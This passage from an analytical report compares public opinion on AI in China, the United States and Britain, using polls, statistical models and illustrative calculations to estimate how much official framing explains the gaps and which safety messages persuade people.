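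Courts offered some reassurance. In June a court in Guangzhou published its ruling that a technology company had illegally dismissed a graphic designer whose work AI had taken over. The company had paid him 41,000 yuan (about $6,000) in severance and had to pay another 35,000. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Workers who find that enforcement is weak may stop believing the official promise of protection.

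None of this seems to have turned people against AI. An analyst in Beijing told Chan and Fu that there appeared to be "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere. The blunter official language of 2025 did not visibly lower Chinese hopes either. In Ipsos' surveys, the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products was 78% in 2022 and 85% in spring 2026. But the 2026 survey came before Xi Jinping's "double-edged sword" speech in July and the State Council's employment guidelines in October. The next Ipsos round will be a better test, and it should repeat the question about whether workers expect to lose their jobs, because messages tend to change opinion most on the subject they discuss.

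The Wuhan case is evidence that the Chinese public can influence the official message on AI, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that message influences the public. Officials had praised AI's economic benefits for years before the dispute, which may have helped keep general hopes high even as workers became anxious.

### Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October, he announced an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

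The "hoax" remark is a useful test because it ran counter to events. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and how public attention to AI risk surged. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If Republican voters took their cue from Trump, their worry should have fallen, or at least risen less than Democrats' did.

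The parties already differed before the remark, but the gap was fairly new. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap among 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025. By the spring of 2026, YouGov was finding Democrats more worried than Republicans. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a similar result on jobs from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June.

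Two polls from soon after the remark also give results by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on one of them, whose tables cover 1,401 registered voters (Economist/YouGov, 2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises the other, a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

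| Dates | Source | Opinion | Democrats, % | Republicans, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46 | 37 | 9 |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| June | The Star | Worried about AI taking a job in their household | 61 | 47 | 14 |
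| 25–27 July | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| *14 September* | | *Trump's "hoax" remark* | | | |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 24–28 September | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | 22 |

The gap is widest in the two polls after the remark, but most of the questions differ, and only the three about the pace of development are similar enough to compare. Between July and late September, agreement fell by 2 points among Republicans and rose by 8 among Democrats, so the formula gives −2 − 8 = −10 points. Between May and late September, agreement fell by 14 points among Republicans and by 1 among Democrats, which gives −14 − (−1) = −13 points.

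The change is about the same size whether it is measured from May or July, but from May it comes from Republicans becoming calmer, and from July it comes from Democrats becoming more alarmed. YouGov's answers add up to 100% in May but only 89% in July, probably because the July poll let people say they weren't sure. The September answers add up to 99%, so May is the better match, but it was four months before Trump's remark, which leaves more time for other causes.

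Chance could also account for much of the change. Each party's figure has a margin of error of roughly five points. The change in the gap combines four such figures, so its margin is about √(4 × 5²) = 10 points. The figures also come from two polling organisations. They suggest that Republicans followed Trump to some extent, but don't establish it.

Polling over a longer period gives better reason to think that party matters. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in mid-September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A remark made a few days before the 2026 poll can't have produced a difference that took years to develop.

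The arrival of a new president may have changed American opinion on AI. According to a Pew Research Center passage reposted by the blog prorevnews (2026), the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points between 2023, under Joe Biden, and June 2025, under Trump. Democratic concern rose, and the parties ended level at about 50%. People often trust the government more when their own party runs it, and some of that trust may extend to the technology the government promotes. Democrats may also have come to dislike AI because Trump likes it. If so, an official message can calm the president's supporters and raise fear among the president's opponents, and both count as effects of official framing.

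However, Gallup (2026) found that trust among Republicans also fell, from 41% to 35% in a year, while their president was enthusiastic about AI. This was the largest drop of any party group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. Experience and news evidently influenced them too.

Most Republicans did not adopt the position that AI's risks are a hoax. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Labow reports that the two parties hardly differed on the government's duty to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders found that about eight in ten of all adults considered this duty extremely or very important. These results show that most Republicans still thought AI had risks to manage, though not that they rejected Trump's remark itself, since a person can think the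 extinction warnings exaggerated and still want AI controlled.

A leader's cue can sway people only if they know the leader's position, and many Republicans may not have formed a view of Trump's AI policy. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Asked whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know.

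Republican politicians also sent conflicting cues. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays a finding by the news channel MS NOW that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks seriously. Republican voters who worried about AI could find leaders in their own party who agreed. In Zaller's account, people with doubts are most able to resist a message when their party's leaders disagree about it. Republicans heard little such disagreement about Nixon's wage controls in 1971.

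Overall public opinion seems to have changed little. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* put the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly at 65% around the start of June, and YouGov put it at 63% in late July. The Associated Press and NORC found 64% in late September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The warnings and the dismissal may have cancelled each other out, or neither may have had much effect on these questions. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so the president's remark did not settle the question for most Americans.

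Trump then moved some way towards the public's view. On 7 October Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought the administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough. The president had announced the task force three days earlier, and the "guardrails" remark came a month later. This is the order one would expect if public opinion influenced the president, but the midterm elections and a revolt among Republican lawmakers happened in the same weeks, and either could have changed the message. Trump also did not change course entirely. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

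The two September polls by party ended before the task force was announced, so they can't show whether Republicans followed Trump back towards caution. If his September remark had calmed Republicans, some of their worry should have returned when his language softened in October and November. If they had instead been diverging from Democrats for years, the softer language should have made no difference. A good test would ask the same people the same question before September, in late September and in December. Even then, a rise in Republican worry would be harder to attribute to Trump than a fall in September, because in the autumn his message moved with events and no longer against them.

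### Britain after Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain's Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, published on the opening day, warned that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. By January 2025 the new Labour government was talking about public services and growth instead, a sharper and faster change of message about AI than in most democracies.

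British worry about AI had risen before the summit. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, but in 2023 the share rose by 10 points. YouGov attributed this to ChatGPT and to warnings such as the statement on extinction that AI executives and researchers had signed in May. Ministers may have called the summit partly in response to the same headlines. The question measures how AI ranks against other dangers, so the rise doesn't show how likely people thought extinction was.

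The government runs its own tracker survey, Public Attitudes to Data and AI, which began in 2021. It repeats the same questions, which removes the problem of comparing different pollsters, and its telephone interviews reach some people with little digital experience, whom online polls miss. But its waves have been roughly a year apart, and each interviews new people. The waves before and after the Bletchley summit are also separated by a year of new AI products and news coverage, so the tracker could detect a change in opinion but could hardly show that the summit caused it.

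Comparing groups within the tracker would help show whether framing changed opinion. Labour voters had more reason than Conservatives to listen to the growth message of 2025, because it came from their own party. If they became more hopeful about AI while Conservatives did not, framing would be a plausible cause. If both groups' views changed in the same way, events or experience with the technology would be more likely causes.

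Other surveys give little sign that the growth message worked. In Public First's polls, young Britons became less optimistic between 2023 and 2026, while the government became more enthusiastic. In Ipsos' surveys, the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose half as much as in France and less than half as much as in Germany between 2022 and 2025. Almost all of that period came before the growth message, so the summit and its warnings might instead explain the slower rise. But Britain differs from its neighbours in many ways, and three countries are too few to tell whether they do.

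In a speech on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham changed the British message again by warning of "a dangerous tipping point". Like the Bletchley summit, the speech followed months of news about AI's dangers, so a rise in worry in the next polls would not show that the speech had influenced people. Polls could also ask about AI building itself without human control. If worry about this rose more among people who had heard the speech than among equally attentive people who had not, that would be slightly stronger evidence of the speech's influence.

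## Estimating how much of the gap framing explains

Chinese hopes for AI stayed high after officials began to talk openly about job losses, while many young Americans and Britons lost hope as their governments promoted AI. Opinion evidently depends on much more than official messages. Economic growth, trust in government, everyday use of AI, age, income and culture could each explain part of the 47-point gap between China and the United States on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Nobody has measured all of these factors, along with exposure to official messages, in the same Chinese and American respondents. Any estimate of how much each factor explains is therefore rough, but evidence from other countries makes some estimates much less likely than others.

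### Growth and trust

People who have seen pay rise as new technology arrived may expect the same from AI. Between 1990 and 2023, output per person, after inflation, rose more than tenfold in China and by roughly two-thirds in the United States, according to World Bank figures.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) showed people in seven countries pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. In every country people leaned towards proposals that put safety ahead of innovation, but the preference was weakest in China and India, and in China it could be due to chance. They suggest economic growth as an explanation. It explains the similarity between China and India better than media control does, because Indians can hear opposition parties attack their government. They call this interpretation plausible but did not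 test it.

Economic growth doesn't predict opinion well in other countries, though. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed Pew interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies from the winter of 2019–20. Among respondents who gave a clear answer, 78% in Japan and 70% in Italy said AI had mostly been good for society, despite decades of very slow growth. Only 54% said so in Malaysia, where the economy had grown much faster.

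Trust in government matches opinion on AI more closely. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, an average of 54% of respondents across the countries surveyed trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and Stanford HAI notes that Americans were the least trusting. Its chart leaves out China, but trust there is probably high, since 77% of Chinese respondents trusted the central government even in the 2018 list experiment.

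| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI, 2025, % | Excited about AI products, 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81 | 61 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 76 |
| Malaysia | 73 | 71 |
| Thailand | 70 | 77 |
| India | 65 | 79 |
| South Korea | 46 | 74 |
| Australia | 46 | 36 |
| Canada | 40 | 26 |
| Britain | 39 | 29 |
| Japan | 32 | 47 |
| United States | 31 | 33 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.75. A straight line fitted through these 11 countries rises by 0.86 points of excitement for each point of trust, so on this line a country as trusting as Singapore would be about 43 points more excited than the United States. That is most of the 50-point gap in excitement between China and the United States. But countries that trust their governments more also differ in wealth, growth and culture, and the slope includes the effects of those differences. South Koreans and Australians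 trust their governments equally, yet their excitement differs by 38 points.

Trust in AI oversight also depends on the institution. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Singaporeans trust their own government, universities and armed forces to oversee AI but have little confidence in the United States, China or international organisations. A Thai study in the review by Biały and colleagues found that trust in the government's use of AI depended largely on trust in the government generally. Another study in the review found that general information about AI ethics had little effect on people's trust or policy views, and that existing trust was a stronger predictor. So a government may find it hard to build this trust with a campaign about AI.

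### What a statistical model can separate

Comparing individuals within each country helps separate trust from some of the factors that accompany it. Rice and Wu's main model estimates the chance that a person calls AI good for society by adding a figure for the person's country to contributions from several characteristics. The table shows how much one step up each scale adds to that chance, along with the odds ratio from a second model, which is the factor by which one step multiplies the odds of a favourable answer.

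| Characteristic | Scale | Added chance per step, points | Odds ratio per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, military, news media, scientists and business leaders, averaged | 1 to 4 | 10.2 | 1.66 |
| View of science's effect on society | 1 to 3 | 11.2 | 1.72 |
| Thinks public spending on research is worthwhile | No or yes | 7.5 | 1.39 |
| How often the person sees science news | 1 to 4 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
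| Rating of how well the news covers science | 1 to 4 | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| Being a man | No or yes | 8.3 | 1.53 |
| Education | One standard deviation | 2.8 | 1.15 |
| Religiousness | About one standard deviation | −3.5 | 0.84 |
| Age | One year | −0.1 | 1.00 |

If Chinese respondents averaged a full step more than Americans on the trust scale, the model would predict a gap of about 10 points, a quarter of what the line through the countries implied. A full step would be a large difference, because the average across the 20 economies was 2.74 and the top of the scale is 4. Adding half a step of extra optimism about science would bring the total to about 16 points. Mainland China was not in the survey, so this assumes that trust has the same effect there as elsewhere.

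The model's closest measure of official framing is how often people see science news. Someone who often sees it is about 5 points more likely to approve of AI than someone who never does. When Rice and Wu ran the second model separately for each economy, this measure was a significant predictor in only three of the 20, compared with 17 for trust and 19 for the view of science. However, the model holds trust constant, so it leaves out any influence that news has by making people more trusting. Pew also asked about science news in general, and a person can see plenty of it without seeing anything from the government.

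All the variables together explain about 14% of the variation in people's answers, and country alone explains about 7%. A 7% share is compatible with large gaps between countries, such as the 41 points between France (43%) and India (85%), because most variation in a yes-or-no answer is between people in the same country. With 65% saying yes overall, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Country accounts for 6.7% of that, or 0.0152. The square root of 0.0152 is about 0.12, so a typical country was about 12 points from the average, and a gap of 47 points would be very unusual.

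The model's country figures are less reliable. Rice and Wu compare each country with the United States, and after the adjustments every other country is more favourable to AI. France is 7 points ahead, although approval among the people in the model was 11 points lower in France (46%) than in the United States (57%). The other variables would have to account for an 18-point shift between two fairly similar publics, which looks like too much for variables with effects of this size.

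### Use, age and culture

Everyday use could make people hopeful because they see AI save them time. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, employees in China and several other emerging economies reported far more regular use of AI at work than Western employees did. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Stanford HAI points out that across whole populations, AI use rises with a country's income, the reverse of the pattern among these employees.

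Using AI doesn't always lead people to trust it, either. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share in the Asia-Pacific region. That fits Zilan Qian's argument that people in China feel they have to use AI.

Age explains almost none of the gap between China and the United States. In Rice and Wu's model, people 40 years apart in age differ by only about 4 points, and the median age is about the same in both countries. Personal income doesn't explain much either, because Edelman found a gap of 25 to 29 points at every income level.

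Culture is harder to rule out because people use the word for almost any lasting difference between countries. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) made it more precise in *Conditional Values*, using provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. They sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable group to 62.2% in the most favourable, a gap of 13 points. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of approval overall and among the leading predictors in every country. But a group of religious and traditional countries had the highest average approval without being especially optimistic about science.

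Opinion can also change faster than culture. Italians were the eighth most favourable of 20 publics in early 2020, but by 2025 they were among the five most worried of the 25 that Pew Research Center surveyed. The questions were different, but a stable national character can hardly explain so large a change in ranking.

### Seventy-one German and Chinese futures

A small comparison of Germany and China comes closest to testing the attitude model, in which framing changes weights and persuasion changes evaluations. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as raise the standard of living or know people's secrets. Sixty people in China and 52 in Germany each rated 15 of them, chosen at random, from −100 to +100.

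| Average rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 11.9 | 22.2 |
| Risky | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| Beneficial | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Good overall | 19.7 | −11.9 |

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how the risk and benefit of each statement combined into its overall rating. Leaving out a small term that was not significant, the equations are

Germany: overall = −10.3 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

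China: overall = +10.3 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Putting the Chinese averages into the German equation gives an overall rating of −10.3 − 0.337 × 3.5 + 0.715 × 21.5, or about +4. The German averages give about −11. So if Germans had perceived as much risk and benefit as the Chinese respondents did, their overall rating would have risen by about 15 points, half the gap between the countries.

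The other half of the gap comes from the different starting points of the two equations. Chinese respondents rated a statement at about +10 even when they saw neither risk nor benefit in it, while Germans rated it at −10. That general goodwill among Chinese respondents could come from growth, trust or years of favourable coverage. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in the Chinese government, which they did not measure. The weights on risk and benefit don't fit a framing account. If Chinese media had taught people to think mainly about AI's benefits, benefits should count for more in the Chinese equation than in the German one, but they count for less, and risks count for more.

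The researchers recruited participants through their own networks of friends and colleagues, most participants had degrees, and only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement. On a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, the two groups scored almost the same on positive feelings. The equations therefore give only a weak reason to doubt that weights explain the gap. A 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found that Chinese participants accepted AI more than Germans did but did not fear it any less. The Ipsos figures, corrected for guarded answers, suggest the same.

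### Comparing countries in pairs

Excitement about AI products is 50 points higher in China than in the United States but only 9 points higher than in South Korea, whose journalists and opposition parties are free to attack the government. The other 41 points separate two democracies, South Korea and the United States, so one-party control of the media can't be the reason for them.

South Korea's government also promotes AI, so this comparison tests only the added effect of China's media control. The two publics agree less than the excitement figures suggest. Only 14% of South Koreans expect AI to improve the job market and 55% expect it to make it worse, while 77% of Chinese respondents expect AI to help the economy. Open debate may have left South Koreans just as keen on AI products but more aware of the harm to workers.

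Excitement in India, Thailand and Indonesia is between 76% and 79%, even closer to China's 83%. Journalists in all three countries face pressure, but none of their governments controls what people hear as thoroughly as the Chinese Communist Party does. The clearest difference is in nervousness, which is above 60% in India and Thailand but 40% in China. If China's media control affects the answers at all, it may do more to reduce reported worry than to increase excitement.

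Taiwan is a useful comparison because it shares a language and much of its culture with mainland China but has a free press. In Rice and Wu's data, 80% of Taiwanese who gave a clear answer thought AI was good for society. Two years later, 78% of Ipsos' mainland respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. The questions differ, so the figures show only that a Chinese-speaking public can be very hopeful about AI without Party rule. State control of television doesn't guarantee hope, since 63% of Russians approved of AI in the same survey, a smaller share than in Sweden, Spain or Italy.

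The English-speaking countries are the best evidence that official enthusiasm isn't enough to make the public enthusiastic about AI. The American and British governments both promoted AI warmly in 2025, but in 2026 only 33% of Americans and 29% of Britons were excited about it. Ipsos also places Canada and Australia in this more nervous, less excited group, and New Zealand's figures are similar. These countries have had governments of different parties with different AI policies, so the current message from any one of them can't be the main cause. They share a language, so their citizens read many of the same American stories, including the warnings of AI executives. Cultural differences between these countries and others could therefore partly be differences in the news people read.

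According to Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans' Skepticism of AI* (2026), many experts attribute the gap partly to the American government's lack of a clear public vision of AI's benefits, in contrast to China, Japan and India. The political scientist Baobao Zhang adds that Americans feel burdened with the risks and have little say over how AI is used. Britain is a problem for the first explanation, because Keir Starmer's government offered such a vision, built around hospitals and schools. Japan is another, because fewer than half of Japanese are excited about AI. Edelman found that most Chinese who trust AI also feel that others are forcing it on them, which weakens Zhang's point about having little say.

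### Genetically modified food

China's government has also promoted a technology that much of its public rejected. It put billions of yuan into research on genetically modified (GM) crops and in 2009 certified two strains of GM rice as safe. But *Public Perception of Genetically-Modified (GM) Food* (2018), a survey of 2,063 Chinese consumers by Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker, found that only 11.9% viewed GM food positively, while 41.4% were neutral and 46.7% negative. 13.8% thought it was a form of bioterrorism aimed at China.

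Control of the main broadcaster clearly doesn't let the state persuade the public to accept any technology it likes. But the official message on GM food was never as favorable or as unified as the message on AI. In 2013 Xi Jinping urged bold research but caution in spreading the crops. Cui Yongyuan, a famous former presenter on state television, campaigned against GM food and released a documentary about it in 2014. The public was hearing well-known people disagree, the condition under which Zaller's theory predicts resistance.

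The 2008 milk scandal also made it harder for the government to promote GM food. Milk adulterated with melamine had made about 300,000 Chinese infants ill, which gave people good reason to doubt officials who vouched for the safety of food. AI has caused no comparable disaster in China. Most people know it as an app that saves them time, while GM food offered shoppers no visible benefit. The GM case suggests that if an AI product harmed many Chinese children, trust could fall quickly and years of promotion would not restore it.

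### An illustrative calculation

The figures so far are enough for a rough calculation of how much of the 47-point gap official framing might explain. The result is illustrative, because it depends on six assumptions:

1. The American and South Korean figures are right as they stand.
2. Ipsos' connected sample makes China look more hopeful than it is by 0, 5 or 10 points. The highest figure is the difference in pessimism that Edelman found between the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents and the whole sample.
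3. Guarded answers add another 0, 5 or 14 points. The last two are the overstatement of trust in local and central government in 2018.
4. The same corrections apply to excitement as to the question about benefits and drawbacks.
5. Years of official promotion in China have had the same effect as one message in an experiment, about 0.2 standard deviations, and American promotion has had none.
6. Without one-party control of the media, the Chinese public would be as excited as South Korea's.

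The fifth assumption is in standard deviations and needs converting into percentage points. If opinions follow a bell curve and 75% of people are hopeful, making everyone 0.2 standard deviations less hopeful leaves 68% hopeful, so promotion accounts for 7 points.

| Percentage points | No corrections | Small corrections | Large corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gap | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Connected sample | −0 | −5 | −10 |
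| Guarded answers | −0 | −5 | −14 |
| Gap left to explain | 47 | 37 | 23 |
| Official promotion | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Media control | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Framing in total | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Framing as a share of the gap left | 30% | 19% | 35% |

The estimate for media control is zero in the last two columns because even a 10-point correction lowers Chinese excitement from 83% to 73%, just below South Korea's 74%. So the more a reader distrusts the Chinese figures, the less of the gap media control can explain.

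The shares in the bottom row look more stable than they are because all three columns use the same figure for promotion and the same comparison country. Changing one assumption at a time in the column with small corrections gives very different results.

| Changed assumption | Framing, points | Share of the 37-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 19% |
| Messages about AI have no lasting effect | 0 | 0% |
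| Half of a 10-point effect of trust comes from official messages | 12 | 32% |
| Repetition has built the effect up to 0.5 standard deviations | 18 | 49% |
| Without media control, China would resemble Japan | 33 | 89% |

Japan is a poor stand-in for China because its public has neither strongly positive nor strongly negative feelings about AI products, and it has not had China's growth. South Korea, India, Thailand and Indonesia are closer to China in both respects, but using any of them instead still gives an estimate of zero for media control. The possible effect of repeated exposure is much harder to dismiss, because no experiment has followed people through years of evening news.

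The most reasonable estimate therefore seems to be that framing explains a fifth to a half of the corrected gap, or roughly 7 to 18 points. This estimate covers only hope about AI products. The surveys don't show that Chinese people fear AI less than Americans do, and they include few questions about losing control of it, so no similar calculation is possible for the risks where official messages might matter most.

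The calculation also leaves out the American side. Some of the gap may exist because Americans hear so many warnings about AI, and in experiments warnings shifted their views more than promises did. These warnings are frames too, but they are not official, and most contradict the government.

### When the state takes credit for growth

A critic could object that the calculation counts the effects of trust and growth separately from framing, although framing partly produces them. Chinese officials constantly tell people that the Party made the country rich, and a person who believes this will trust the Party to manage AI and expect AI to bring more growth. On this view, much of what the calculation attributes to trust and growth is due to official framing.

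Beijing students who read foreign news became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about growth, so control of information evidently supports both trust in the government and optimism about growth. To allow for this, one row of the table attributes half of the trust effect to official messages, which raises framing's share from 19% to 32%. But the broadcasts in Pan and colleagues' study changed views on policy without changing trust in the government, so trust probably takes much longer to build than an opinion on one issue.

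People can also check that their incomes have risen, which is partly why a claim that the Party deserves credit is persuasive. Growth and official promotion then reinforce each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth alone would raise a public's hope about AI by 10 points and promotion alone would raise it by 3, but that both together raise it by 20. The remaining 7 points need both causes, and no statistical method can assign them to one. Framing therefore accounts for 10 points if we measure how much hope would fall if the messages stopped, but only 3 if we measure how much the same messages would raise hope in a country without growth. The second measure is the relevant one for a government in a slow-growing country that hopes to copy China's optimism, and Britain's experience since January 2025 suggests that the effect there is small.

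## Building political support for safety measures

People can like AI and still want rules for it. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 80% of people across 32 countries wanted disclosure when a product uses AI, including 86% in China and 82% in the United States. The two countries are 47 points apart on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks but only four points apart on disclosure. So campaigners don't need to make an optimistic public pessimistic to win its support for safety measures. Disclosure is easy to support, though, because respondents give up nothing, and a question that involved a trade-off would be a harder test.

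### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg ran such a test as a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature counts. The packages were made-up proposals for regulating AI, each with three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI
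- its authors, either government authorities or technology firms
- its reach, either national or international

Each of the 14,239 participants chose one proposal from each of nine pairs: three on AI at work, three on AI in policing and three on AI in war. A computer filled in the proposals' features at random. Before each set of three pairs, participants read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

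People chose 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. The gap of 12 points understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't show which purpose people preferred. If *p* is the share who choose safety when the purposes differ, then

0.56 = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p*

which makes *p* about 0.61. Six in ten people therefore chose safety when they had to weigh it against innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, or roughly 53 to 47.

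Direct questions produce more lopsided answers. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 American voters in which 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation and 19% put innovation first. Few people will say they oppose the public interest, so the 61% is a better guide to how much support remains when a proposal has other features that people like or dislike.

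| Country | "AI requires regulation", average from 1 to 7 | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety, but could be chance | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
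| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

China's first place in the second column calls for some caution, because Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to different habits in using rating scales. The other columns avoid this problem because respondents chose between two proposals.

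People who thought AI more of a risk than an opportunity leaned further towards safety, as did people who found its effects unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. This doesn't prove that raising perceived risk would raise support for safety measures by the same amount, since people weren't randomly assigned their views of AI's risks. In the American experiment with invented articles, the frightening article lowered support for developing AI much more than it raised support for federal regulation.

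Trust in the government was not significantly linked to support for regulation. Chinese people may be hopeful about AI partly because they trust the state to manage it, but this finding suggests that this trust doesn't make them want fewer rules.

Support for international rules is weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for a treaty. Most publics in the experiment favoured international rules more strongly for war than for work or policing, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for war and Americans had no clear preference. Poushter and colleagues found that across 25 countries a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. People in other countries would probably find it hard to trust a treaty that left each signatory to check its own compliance.

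### Which harm to talk about

In democracies, campaigners have to decide which risk to mention first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

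Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this explanation.

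The method measures only the relative strength of messages, so a message can rank last and still persuade many people. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings and resignations of September 2026. By the end of that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Repeating the test might well produce a different order.

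British evidence suggests that people respond poorly to warnings about the distant future at first, but more favourably after thinking about them. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the web version of Stone's *The UK AI Compass* (2026), describes a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults. Participants moved a dial between 0 and 100, with 50 as neutral, as they listened to recordings of five messages. Afterwards they gave each message a considered rating.

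| Message | Ten seconds in | End of recording | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain can lead in trusted AI through innovation and growth | 62.5 | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| Workers and unions should have a say in how firms use AI | 61.9 | 68.8 | 72.2 |
| An independent regulator should be able to switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| We must prevent runaway risks and keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 66.1 | Above 67.1 |

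The growth message had the highest score at first and the lowest after reflection. Its average fell only slightly, but its rating rose from 65 to 75 among the people most enthusiastic about AI and markets and fell from 64 to 60 among those with no settled view. The message about runaway risks dipped just below neutral in the moments after the recording ended, then rose on reflection. The text of the study doesn't include its final rating, but it must be above the growth message's 67.1, which was the lowest.

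A fifth message, about paying writers and artists whose work companies use to train AI, scored highest, at 75.4. Diffusion concludes that the strongest messages name a responsible actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. That is plausible, but the messages also covered different subjects, so people may simply care more about artists than about growth. A fair test would keep the subject the same and add or remove the named actor. The ratings also measure how persuasive people found a message, not whether it changed their minds.

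### Would worry about jobs produce rules on loss of control?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when people demand action on AI's everyday harms, politicians may build institutions that can also deal with catastrophic ones. They take environmental policy as their model, since worries about dirty air, disappearing species and energy supplies eventually merged into one cause. They hope AI policy will develop in a similar way, but warn that it could stop at symbolic measures such as age limits on chatbots.

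How justified this hope is depends on which remedy each worry calls for. The table gives a rough judgement of what each measure would do.

| Measure | Job losses | Harm to children | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, severance pay and retraining | Helps | No effect | No effect |
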